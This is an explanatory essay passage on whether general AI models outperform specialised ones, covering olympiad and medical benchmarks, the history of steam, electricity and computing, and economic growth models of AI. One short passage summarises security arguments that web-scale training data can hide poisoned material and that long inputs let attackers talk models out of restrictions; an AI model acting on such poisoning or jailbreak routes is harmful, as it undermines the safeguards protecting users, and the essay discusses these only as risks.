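In the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school pupils attempt six proofs worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the leading AI systems of that year, which were specialists. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It was trained on 80 million problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), and during the contest it trained again on variations of each problem until it found a proof. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, and it solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal notation. People had to translate the problems into formal notation, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

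| Contest | System | Points out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Human translation; up to three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 35 | Ordinary language; 4.5-hour limit |
| 2026 | Nemotron, with two mathematics specialists | 30 | Ordinary language; 4.5-hour limit; official grading |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia; Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | Time limit; official grading |
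| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in its maker's coding software | 42 | AI grading, which past medallists reviewed |

Preparation still made a large difference to olympiad results in 2025. Gemini was general in origin, but Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind gave it extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and hints on olympiad problems. Chen (2026) recalls in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI's entry also earned 35 points. The models that *MathArena* (2025) covers earned less than 40% on the same problems.

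By 2026, specialisation mattered less at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of 666 human contestants got full marks, and Huawei and Xiaohongshu both claimed that score for their models, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The scores don't show how much olympiad training the two models had. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that an investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, but that AI agents graded his test. Claude Fable 5 is a more useful case because Anthropic sells it for general work. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that it fully solved all six problems inside Anthropic's ordinary coding software.

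Moshkov, Ge and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). They made two specialists from NVIDIA's general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, one by training it on written proofs and one by reinforcement learning. All three versions used the same procedure for writing, checking and revising proofs on 30 test problems. The general version earned 162 of 210 points and the specialists 165 and 180. Extra computing may account for part of the specialists' lead, because they wrote far more. In a related test with 128 first attempts per problem, the general version produced about 0.3 billion tokens (word fragments), the reinforcement-learning specialist 0.76 billion and the other specialist 1.6 billion.

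The two specialists had different weaknesses. In the first round they produced acceptable proofs for 18 problems between them, but only six of those were solved by both. With twice as many attempts, the reinforcement-learning specialist solved just one of the five problems that only the other had solved. Small changes in training can evidently change which problems a model fails on, even within one subject, and this modestly supports the variety claim.

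### A comparison from medicine

In late 2025 Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 medical test items to two commercial assistants built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better, and GPT-5 scored highest. Some items were exam questions and others came from HealthBench, a test designed by GPT-5's maker, OpenAI, so GPT-5 may have had an advantage. Doctors also use the specialised assistants to find and cite current research, which exam questions hardly test. The result weakens the assumption that AI systems labelled as medical are better at medicine, but it doesn't establish which system a hospital should buy.

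### Where specialists have kept their lead

Chess engines, protein-structure predictors and weather models have held out much better against general models.

| | Input and output | Source of practice | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | A position; a move | Unlimited games against itself | The rules of chess |
| Protein-structure predictor | A sequence of amino acids; a three-dimensional shape | Structures measured in laboratories | Slow, costly measurement |
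| Weather model | Today's weather on a global grid; later weather on the same grid | Decades of records | The weather that follows |

In August 2025 Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models, which o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200. His own rating peaked at 2,882, and the best chess engines are rated well above that. Later models may play much better than o3, but they would have to improve on it by a wide margin to match those engines.

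Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, whose accuracy set a new standard in 2021. In weather forecasting, specialised models that learn from data have been overtaking specialised physics-based ones. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, was trained on about four decades of records and beat the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The centre put its own learned model into daily service in February 2025. This evidence is too old to rule out that a general system could compete in late 2026, but it shows the high standard such a system would have to meet.

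All three tasks have a fixed format and plenty of examples, so developers can put all their effort into one measurable goal. Only chess has an exact simulator that takes little computing power to run. These features can't be the whole explanation, because programming contests also have fixed rules, thousands of old problems and automatic marking, and general models do very well at them. A likely difference is that programming and olympiad problems are written in words and reward a good choice of method, which a language model can learn from text. A chess engine instead searches millions of positions a second and a weather model transforms a huge grid of numbers, and knowledge of history or law helps little with either.

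### When learning one task affects another

Training a system on one task can improve or worsen its performance on another. This effect is called transfer, and it determines whether learning a wider range of tasks makes a system worse at each one. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*. Task A needs *w* = 2, task B needs *w* = 4, and the error is the squared distance from the right value. Training on one task alone brings its error to 0, but training equally on both leaves *w* at 3, with an error of 1 on each. This is negative transfer, and it disappears if the model has a second adjustable number and a way to identify the task. Transfer is positive if both tasks need the same value and supply equally noisy examples, because pooling the examples then halves the expected squared error.

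Training a model on some programming contests can improve its results on similar ones. Ficek and colleagues started with a general model that solved 16.9% of the problems in a university team contest, with one attempt at each. They trained it on other contests to make a smaller specialist, which solved 51.0%. The contests reward the same kind of algorithm, so the gain is little evidence that training in programming would help with medicine.

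A result by the statistician Charles Stein shows that doing estimation tasks together can reduce their total error, even when the tasks are unrelated. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, discuss this as an argument for general learning, although they favour specialisation. Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each, and every measurement has an error with a variance of 1. Taking the measurements at face value gives a total expected squared error of 10. A method based on Stein's result multiplies all ten measurements by the same factor, 1 − 8/(the sum of their squares), which usually pulls them towards zero. The total expected squared error is then below 10 whatever the true values are.

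El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the result ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee also covers only the total error. If nine of the true values are 0 and the tenth is 5, the total expected error falls from 10 to about 8.0, but the error on the tenth rises from 1 to about 2.7. A company that sells all ten estimates should therefore pool the data, even though a customer who needs only the tenth would be better served by an estimate made without pooling.

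### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that concentrates on one task to do it better than a general system. An animal with traits for many environments rarely has the ideal combination for any one of them, and markets remove firms that fall behind at what their customers need. They expect AI to face the same pressure, because a system that must cover unrelated tasks uses computing power and capacity on them, and the tasks may interfere with one another. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will match a specialist at either task.

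They accept that methods that use more computing tend to overtake methods built on experts' knowledge. They think that as computing grows, developers will need to know less about proteins but will still gain by training a system specifically on them. GenCast fits this description, since it learned from records what meteorologists had spent decades writing into equations, but it only forecasts weather.

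The programming results favour specialised systems when computing resources are limited. Ficek and colleagues' small specialist uses 3 billion parameters at a time, while the unspecialised Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion. On single attempts at IOI 2025, the specialist scored 48.5% and Ultra scored 45.5%. The specialist trailed by one and three percentage points on two other contest tests. It is the better choice for anyone who needs only to solve programming problems and has little computing power.

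But rival systems seldom have equal budgets. A general model can earn money from millions of customers with different needs, which pays for far more training than contest programming could justify. This may be why o3 overtook o1-ioi. The argument from limited resources is strongest in specialist fields valuable enough to attract large budgets of their own, such as protein science and weather forecasting.

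Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception that undermines much of their case. They say a general system could match a specialist if it specialised internally, for instance by sending each request to a different subset of its parameters. Many current models, including Nemotron, already route their work this way. The breadth claim is about what a whole system can take on, so it doesn't depend on whether the system uses uniform machinery or many internal specialists.

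### The case on grounds of safety

El-Mhamdi and colleagues defend specialised systems even where general ones perform better. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated its insides are. Several of their reasons concern security:

- A general model needs varied training data, often from across the web, and in such a mixture people find it harder to spot private or malicious material.
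- With more parameters, a model is harder to protect, because an attacker's examples can bias it without looking unusual.
- A model that accepts longer and more varied inputs gives attackers more ways to talk it out of its restrictions.

They also argue from ordinary engineering. Programmers build complicated software from modules, each with a stated job, so that they can test or replace one without touching the rest. Because SHA-256 does only one thing, which is to turn any file into a short fingerprint, cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and software everywhere relies on it. A module with a narrow job also needs few permissions. If a translation program has no access to the internet or a camera, an attacker who takes it over can do less damage.

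The olympiad systems show the value of a precise specification. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so AlphaProof's accepted proofs were certain to be valid. Nemotron checked proofs written in ordinary language, and its checkers put its total at about 32 points, as did a panel of models from three other companies. Both totals were too high because they included too much credit for answers to two problems, which the official graders gave only one point each.

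El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation doesn't guarantee safety. A recommendation program does one narrow job and can still spread hatred if millions of people act on what it shows them. Some useful jobs, such as translation and drafting emails, are also very hard to specify exactly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are mainly arguing about which systems people should build, but their argument also matters for forecasting, because engineers can list the ways a narrow module may fail, as they can for household wiring.

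### General models that use specialised tools

A language model that can run a chess engine will beat Magnus Carlsen, but so will a child with the same engine on a phone, because the skill at chess comes from the engine. The model adds the ability to recognise a chess problem, choose the right tool and use the answer, and this ability carries over to calculators, databases and weather models.

Tools that a model writes for itself are stronger evidence of generality. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow, simple one that tried every possibility, then compared their outputs on small cases. OpenAI's engineers had designed elaborate checks of this sort for o1-ioi, but o3 learned this one through training. The model took over a small part of the inventor's work, as the role claim predicts, although people still designed the training and decided how to pick the final submissions.

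AutoFyn, software that directs a model through long tasks, shows how much a model's results can still depend on the software around it. Its developers compared it with each provider's own coding software on the 2026 mathematical olympiad. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0. Claude Fable 5 had full marks either way, so the test couldn't have detected any benefit. Better software also had limits, since the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. As with ARC-AGI-3, each score measures a model and its software together.

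If a system can find or write the tools for a new kind of task without anyone modifying it, the system as a whole is general, whether the model does the work itself or calls a program to do it.

Few of the contests in this section meet that condition, because developers had prepared for most of them. The breadth claim also doesn't require a general system to beat every specialist. Better evidence for it is that in 2026 NVIDIA's researchers made both a programming champion and a gold-medal mathematics system from versions of one general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. More training would not turn a chess engine into either. The general model made each new specialist much easier to build, but people still chose the subject, gathered the problems and designed the training.

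## What the history of steam, electricity and computing shows

People also had to find uses for steam engines, electric motors and computers. The record of that work can be used to test whether specialised technologies are alike in the ways that matter, as the contrast with general intelligences assumes. If they are, the history of one should predict the history of the next.

### Why inventors and users wait for each other

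Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995) that general-purpose technologies are pervasive, improve steadily and have "innovational complementarities", meaning that a better version of the technology makes it more worthwhile for its users to invent things of their own. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe split pervasiveness into the range of industries and people that use a technology and the variety of things they do with it. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, so screws have a wide range but little variety.

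The complementarities can lead every firm to delay investing. Suppose a motor maker could design a better motor and a lathe maker could redesign its lathes around electric power, each at a cost of 6. Either change alone would create benefits worth 4, both together would create 20, and the firms would split the benefits equally. A firm that invested alone would get back only 2, but if both invested, each would get 10. Each firm therefore has good reason to wait unless it expects the other to invest, so both could wait for years and then change at the same time.

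Even after one firm has invested, the other may refuse to invest. Its investment would raise the total benefit from 4 to 20, but it would receive only half of the extra 16, or 8. If investing cost it 10 instead of 6, it would not go ahead, although the two firms together would be 6 better off. More customers make the problem worse. When the motor maker improves its motors because of a lathe maker's orders, printers and weavers benefit too, but they pay the lathe maker nothing.

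The theory therefore predicts slow adoption followed by a surge, but not how long the surge will take to arrive. Its standard example is the American factory.

### How factories went electric

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery a year later. According to David (1990), electricity still lit only 3% of American homes in 1899 and drove less than 5% of factory machinery by power capacity. His article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, made this history well known among economists.

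Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, pieced together the reasons from engineers' accounts. A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant.

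The earliest electric factories replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity let the owners bring in power from a dam upriver.

During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for perhaps 40 departments. Factories could now switch off the motors in idle departments, and they typically saved 20 to 25% on coal. But fuel accounted for at most about 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

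The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Factories became brighter and cleaner, and new ones could be built with lighter roofs. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

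Most factories took another two decades or more to reach this stage. Giving every machine its own motor often meant buying five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Toolmakers had to redesign their products, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962. Conversion didn't automatically raise output, so buyers needed expert help. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

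The table covers American manufacturing during the change. Its first and last columns of figures come from Devine, and the middle one is derived from the horsepower statistics in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Share of motor power bought from utilities | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 37% | 146 |
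| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electric motors took over half the work of driving machinery, yet output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years it rose by 72%, as total output grew by 64% while hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that manufacturing productivity growth, counting labour and capital together, went from under 1% a year over three decades to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, so a few unusual industries can't explain the surge.

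However, nobody collected full figures on how many factories gave each machine its own motor, so the link between this change and the surge is inferred from the timing and from engineers' reports. Assembly lines also spread during the 1920s, and the United States restricted immigration, which gave employers another reason to save labour.

Some early supporters of the electric motor misjudged its effects. According to *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993), they hoped it would revive craft shops and end the dominance of large factories. Electricity did reach many small firms that couldn't afford their own power plants. But it also removed limits on the size and layout of buildings, and the technical press began to describe very large factories.

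### Steam and computing beside electricity

Steam took even longer than electricity to affect productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that it added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. In 1869 American factories still got almost half their power from water.

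Steam's delay had a different cause from electricity's, though. Devine points out that switching from water to steam required nothing like the factory redesign that electricity did, because the steam engine turned the same kind of shaft as the waterwheel. Owners chose between steam and water mainly by cost, location and season, and early engines burned a lot of coal. Anyone who had learned from steam to watch the cost of power would have misunderstood electrification, where factory layout mattered far more than that cost.

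Computing seemed to repeat the delay. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now called the Solow paradox. David responded by comparing computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He pointed out that people in 1900 were as far in time from Edison's lamp and first power stations as people in 1990 were from Intel's early memory chips and microprocessors. On this view, the productivity gains hadn't appeared yet because firms hadn't finished reorganising around computers.

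Growth then picked up in the late 1990s, as David's argument suggested it might. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to the production and use of information technology.

| | Starting point | Wide use | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power around 1830, after about 60 years | Added at most 0.02 points a year to growth before 1830, and about 0.4 in 1850–70 |
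| Electricity, US | Edison's first power stations, 1882 | Half of factory drive by 1919, after 37 years | Growth in manufacturing rose from under 1% a year to over 5% in 1919–29 |
| Computing, US | Microprocessor, around 1970 | Half of homes by 2000, after about 30 years | Growth in output per hour across most of the economy rose from about 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.6% in 1996–99 |

The waits before each technology raised productivity appear to get shorter, but this depends on the choice of starting point. Counted from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, the dynamo of 1871 and the first stored-program computer of 1948, the waits are about 118, 48 and 52 years, so computing took longer than electricity. The effects aren't directly comparable either, because the figures for steam are estimates of its own contribution, whereas those for electricity and computing include everything else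 that raised productivity at the time.

The timing also varied between countries. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in battle, in 1904, but had too little electrical industry to exploit its lead. Russia's electricity production per person reached Britain's 1910 level only in 1930.

David (1989) said that the comparison between computers and electricity would have many limitations if people took it very literally. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* later defended it against sceptics who thought that the two technologies had spread in ways that had little in common. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the two eras in more detail and found them similar. They also predicted that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon disagreed, because he thought information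 technology was a lesser invention than electricity.

With half of that period gone, Gordon's prediction has been the more accurate one. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, report that US productivity growth fell from 1.7% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.5% in the decade before the pandemic. AI could still make the rival prediction come true, but so far the size and duration of electricity's effect have been a poor guide to computing's. Computing did resemble electricity in the long delay before it had any effect.

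### Doubts about the category

Part of the resemblance between these technologies comes from how economists choose them. Economists include a technology only if it spreads widely and prompts further inventions, which nobody can confirm in advance. Ben-Ishai and colleagues, who work for Google and its parent company, mention blockchain, nanotechnology and the internet of things as candidates that have so far proved limited. The comparison leaves out technologies that might have spread but didn't, so it can't show how likely a promising technology is to succeed. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity is assuming that AI will succeed on a similar scale.

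Sources also disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. In 2005 the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors listed 24, including the three-masted sailing ship, the aeroplane and nanotechnology. Ding and Dafoe leave out aircraft because aircraft engines have a limited range and variety of uses, but they admit the border is fuzzy. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system, which is a way of organising work, and chemical engineering, which is an academic discipline. The class can't support many detailed forecasts because its members are as different as a sailing ship, an academic discipline and the internet.

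Even electricity's status as a general-purpose technology is open to question. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested it in 2004 by tracing which later patents cited American inventions of the 1920s. They found electrical patents less general than patents in other fields, because a narrower range of later technologies cited them. But patent citations can miss a great deal. For example, a factory owner who rearranged the machines around new motors had no need to patent the layout.

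Another criticism is that the theory doesn't explain how new technologies emerge. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) object in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* that its models have them arrive from outside the economy. This omission matters little when explaining how motors spread through factories, but it matters much more if AI can help invent its own successors, because the forecast then depends on how new technologies emerge.

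### The computer as a test case

The computer is the best historical test of whether generality changes how a technology spreads. Computers, like electricity, took decades to affect productivity statistics, which suggests that the ability to run any program is not enough to put a machine in a different class.

This was probably because computers couldn't work out their own methods. Ben-Ishai and colleagues note that earlier digital technologies needed precise, step-by-step instructions, which could take enormous effort to write. IBM spent roughly 5,000 person-years on the operating system for its System/360 computers in the 1960s. Firms also had to change their records, jobs and procedures to suit the new machines, much as factory owners had to move their lathes.

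New uses spread more easily for computers than for electricity. Engineers had to redesign each kind of machine tool before fitting it with an electric motor. But when VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, appeared in 1979, any owner of a suitable Apple computer could do financial planning by buying a disk. The inventors had to work out the method only once, and copying it cost almost nothing. This difference between specialised technologies affects forecasts, and AI shares the computer's advantage.

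This history is evidence against the idea that having many possible uses is enough to make a technology spread faster. It is weaker evidence about the breadth claim, which concerns machines that can work out how to do new tasks.

### The ladder of generality

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor place general and specialised machines on a single "ladder of generality", where each rung reduces the effort people need to get a machine to do something new. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they see "a gradual increase in generality" in the history of AI and reject a division into general and non-general systems.

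| Rung | What people supply for a new task |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose machine, such as a census tabulator | A new machine |
| Programmable computer | Instructions, which on some early machines meant rewiring |
| Stored-program computer | A program that the machine loads into memory |
| Machine learning | Examples, which people have described in terms the machine can use, and a learning method |
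| Deep learning | Examples in raw form, such as images |
| Pretrained model | Fewer examples, because the model has already learned from a large general collection |
| Instruction-following model | A request in ordinary language |

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes a similar progression in AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built medical programs by interviewing doctors and writing down their knowledge as rules, which could take years. Machine learning programs learned from patient records instead, but somebody still had to translate a scan into terms such as "inflammation" before the program could use it. Deep learning removed much of that translation, but a model that had learned to predict pneumonia from one hospital's cases might not work at a nearby hospital.

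Dhar nevertheless calls pretrained models a "fundamental departure", because people can use one for many tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. He largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the sequence of events, but they disagree about whether the latest change is larger than the earlier ones. A ladder can't settle this because it shows the order of the changes, not their size.

Machines had begun to take over the search for a method well before language models existed. People supplied the program for the census machine and the stored-program computer, but with machine learning they supplied examples and a measure of success, and the computer found the rule. The usual reply to the ladder, that people supplied the program at every earlier step whereas current AI can write its own, therefore doesn't fit every step. If there is a break, it comes when machines began to learn, and specialised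 products such as spam filters already do so.

A smooth fall in effort can also have uneven effects. Suppose a company has many possible uses for a computer. The best is worth $1 million, the second-best 1/2 of that, the third-best 1/3 of that, and so on. The company will set up every use that is worth at least what it costs to set up.

| Cost of setting up each use | Uses that cover their cost | Total value |
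|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | $2.9 million |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $7.5 million |
| $10 | 100,000 | $12.1 million |

Each step multiplies the number of uses by 100 but adds only about $4.6 million in value, so the company's gains continue steadily. But if almost all the uses were worth about $500 each, cutting the cost from $100,000 to $1,000 would make almost none of them worthwhile, and the next cut would make nearly all of them worthwhile at once. The machine would have changed only in degree, like the uranium that reaches critical mass, yet a forecast based on the earlier steps would be badly wrong.

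The ladder also makes the electricity comparison less straightforward than Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* suggest. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, and expect large economic effects to take decades. But if every rung reduces the effort a new task needs, products should follow inventions more quickly than they once did. Both views can be right if the main delay is in reorganising work, as it was in factories. Buying a motor was much easier than rebuilding the factory around it, and a model that accepts requests in plain language doesn't by itself reorganise a hospital or a law firm.

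The ladder measures how much work people need to do to apply a machine, not the work of inventing the next one. People invented every machine on it. Engineers were already using computers to help design chips in the 1970s, but the engineers decided what to design and why. The ladder contains no example of a machine that took over those decisions, so it can't show what would happen if AI did.

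## What economic models predict under each analogy

Economists can calculate what would follow if a machine took over the inventor's decisions, though none has yet done so. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) runs the same model of the American economy twice. The first version, "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", is based on how automation has spread through private business, and in it economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The second, "A.I. as a break with the past", is based on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. In that version incomes become infinite around 2060, which in practice means that growth has exceeded what the model can describe.

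Both versions use the same equations. Their results differ because Jones and Tonetti used a different piece of history in each, so the analogy is an assumption of the model.

### AI as one more tool

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025, first circulated in 2024) treats AI as a way of saving money on tasks that people already do. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If a task makes up 5% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy saves 1%. Acemoglu therefore estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each.

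| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks from 2023 |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Two experiments with early language models |
| Labour's share of total costs | About 53% | Industry data |

The first two inputs give 4.6% of tasks, and the other two give a saving of 14.4% on each. Multiplying the two percentages gives a ten-year rise of 0.66% in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. That is less than 0.07% a year.

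Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. On harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for this reduces his estimate to 0.53%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes slightly higher figures, 0.71% and 0.55%, from a draft he revised a month later. Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (June 2026) still gives his estimate as roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

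The 27% saving is the average of results from two old systems. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with the ChatGPT of early 2023. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-service staff resolved 14% more problems an hour with an assistant based on GPT-3, a model from 2020. Later systems may save more, or less on harder work.

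The 23% is more questionable. Maja Svanberg and colleagues calculated it for computer vision, assuming that developers would have to adapt a system to each task. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year in wages, too little to pay for a custom system. This reasoning suits a specialised technology, but if the breadth claim is true and a general model can check ingredients on request, the bakery has almost no development cost to recover. Raising the 23% to 100% and leaving the other inputs unchanged gives a productivity gain of 2.9% over ten years. If AI also helped with twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be 11.5%.

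Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, which adds up to about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Acemoglu's formula also leaves out any effects of AI on invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he dismisses such effects in a single sentence, although greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu acknowledged that AI might soon do far more than 4.6% of tasks or revolutionise science, but he thought neither was likely.

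Acemoglu's low estimate doesn't follow from comparing AI with electricity. An economist who applied his method to factories in 1900 would have counted the small saving on coal and missed the much larger benefits of rearranging the machines. Acemoglu can reply that those benefits took decades to arrive and his forecast covers only one, but then his estimate is little guide to later decades.

### How one task can hold back the rest

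Models that treat AI as a substitute for workers usually divide production into tasks. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. With two equally weighted tasks, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

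where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of each task that get done. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2}$$

Suppose a law firm drafts contracts and negotiates them, and AI improves only the drafting at first.

| Drafting | Negotiating | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

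Unlimited drafting only doubles the firm's output, because every contract still needs negotiating. Once drafting is a hundred times faster, speeding it up further adds almost nothing to output, while doubling the speed of negotiation nearly doubles it. If AI also takes over negotiation and makes it a hundred times faster, output rises a hundredfold.

The firm could also move its drafters to negotiation. If they were half the staff and negotiate as well as their colleagues, this raises the limit from 2 to 4 but doesn't remove it.

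This makes the gaps in a system's abilities more important than its best score. A system that makes drafting 1,000 times faster but leaves negotiation unchanged doubles the firm's output, whereas one that makes both ten times faster multiplies it by ten. A system with uneven abilities can therefore perform remarkably in demonstrations but produce small economic gains. Fourati's averages, which penalise weak abilities, have the same form, and σ = 0.5 corresponds to his average with *p* = −1.

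If σ were 0.2, unlimited drafting would raise output by only 19%, but if σ were 1 or more, output would have no upper limit even if AI never learned to negotiate. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential, and cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. That estimate suggests that production has bottlenecks, but it measures substitution between machines and workers, not between tasks. Firms may also find ways around a bottleneck, for example by offering standard contracts that nobody negotiates.

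### AI as worker and inventor

In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines gradually take over tasks at a pace set in advance. Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise its two main conclusions: bottlenecks may restrain growth as long as people still do some of the tasks, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

The explosion comes from two loops that reinforce each other. Suppose output depends on the number of workers and on a stock of ideas they can all use at once. Greater output doesn't quickly produce more human workers, but if the workers are machines, a company can use its profits to buy more. Twice as many machines make twice as many goods, and if some of them do research, they also add ideas that make every machine more productive. Doubling the machines then eventually more than doubles output,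 which pays for still more machines. Growth speeds up unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of machines. Jones and Tonetti list papers by Anton Korinek with several co-authors, and one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among those that raise this possibility.

Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on invention and based their estimates on American data. In their model, a firm replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. After twenty years, the machine is about 80% more productive than a worker would have been. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

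These estimates are uncertain. Nobody has kept a record of which tasks were automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool instead, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". Their forecasts have also changed between drafts. In an earlier draft, they forecast that faster growth would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses those figures to illustrate how far economists' views are from those of AI researchers, and attributes most of the disagreement to bottlenecks.

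Economists can forecast modest growth from AI and still expect the technology to advance quickly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very fast and calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He adds that bottlenecks may slow AI's benefits yet hasten its harms, since an attacker needs to break only one essential link, such as the financial system.

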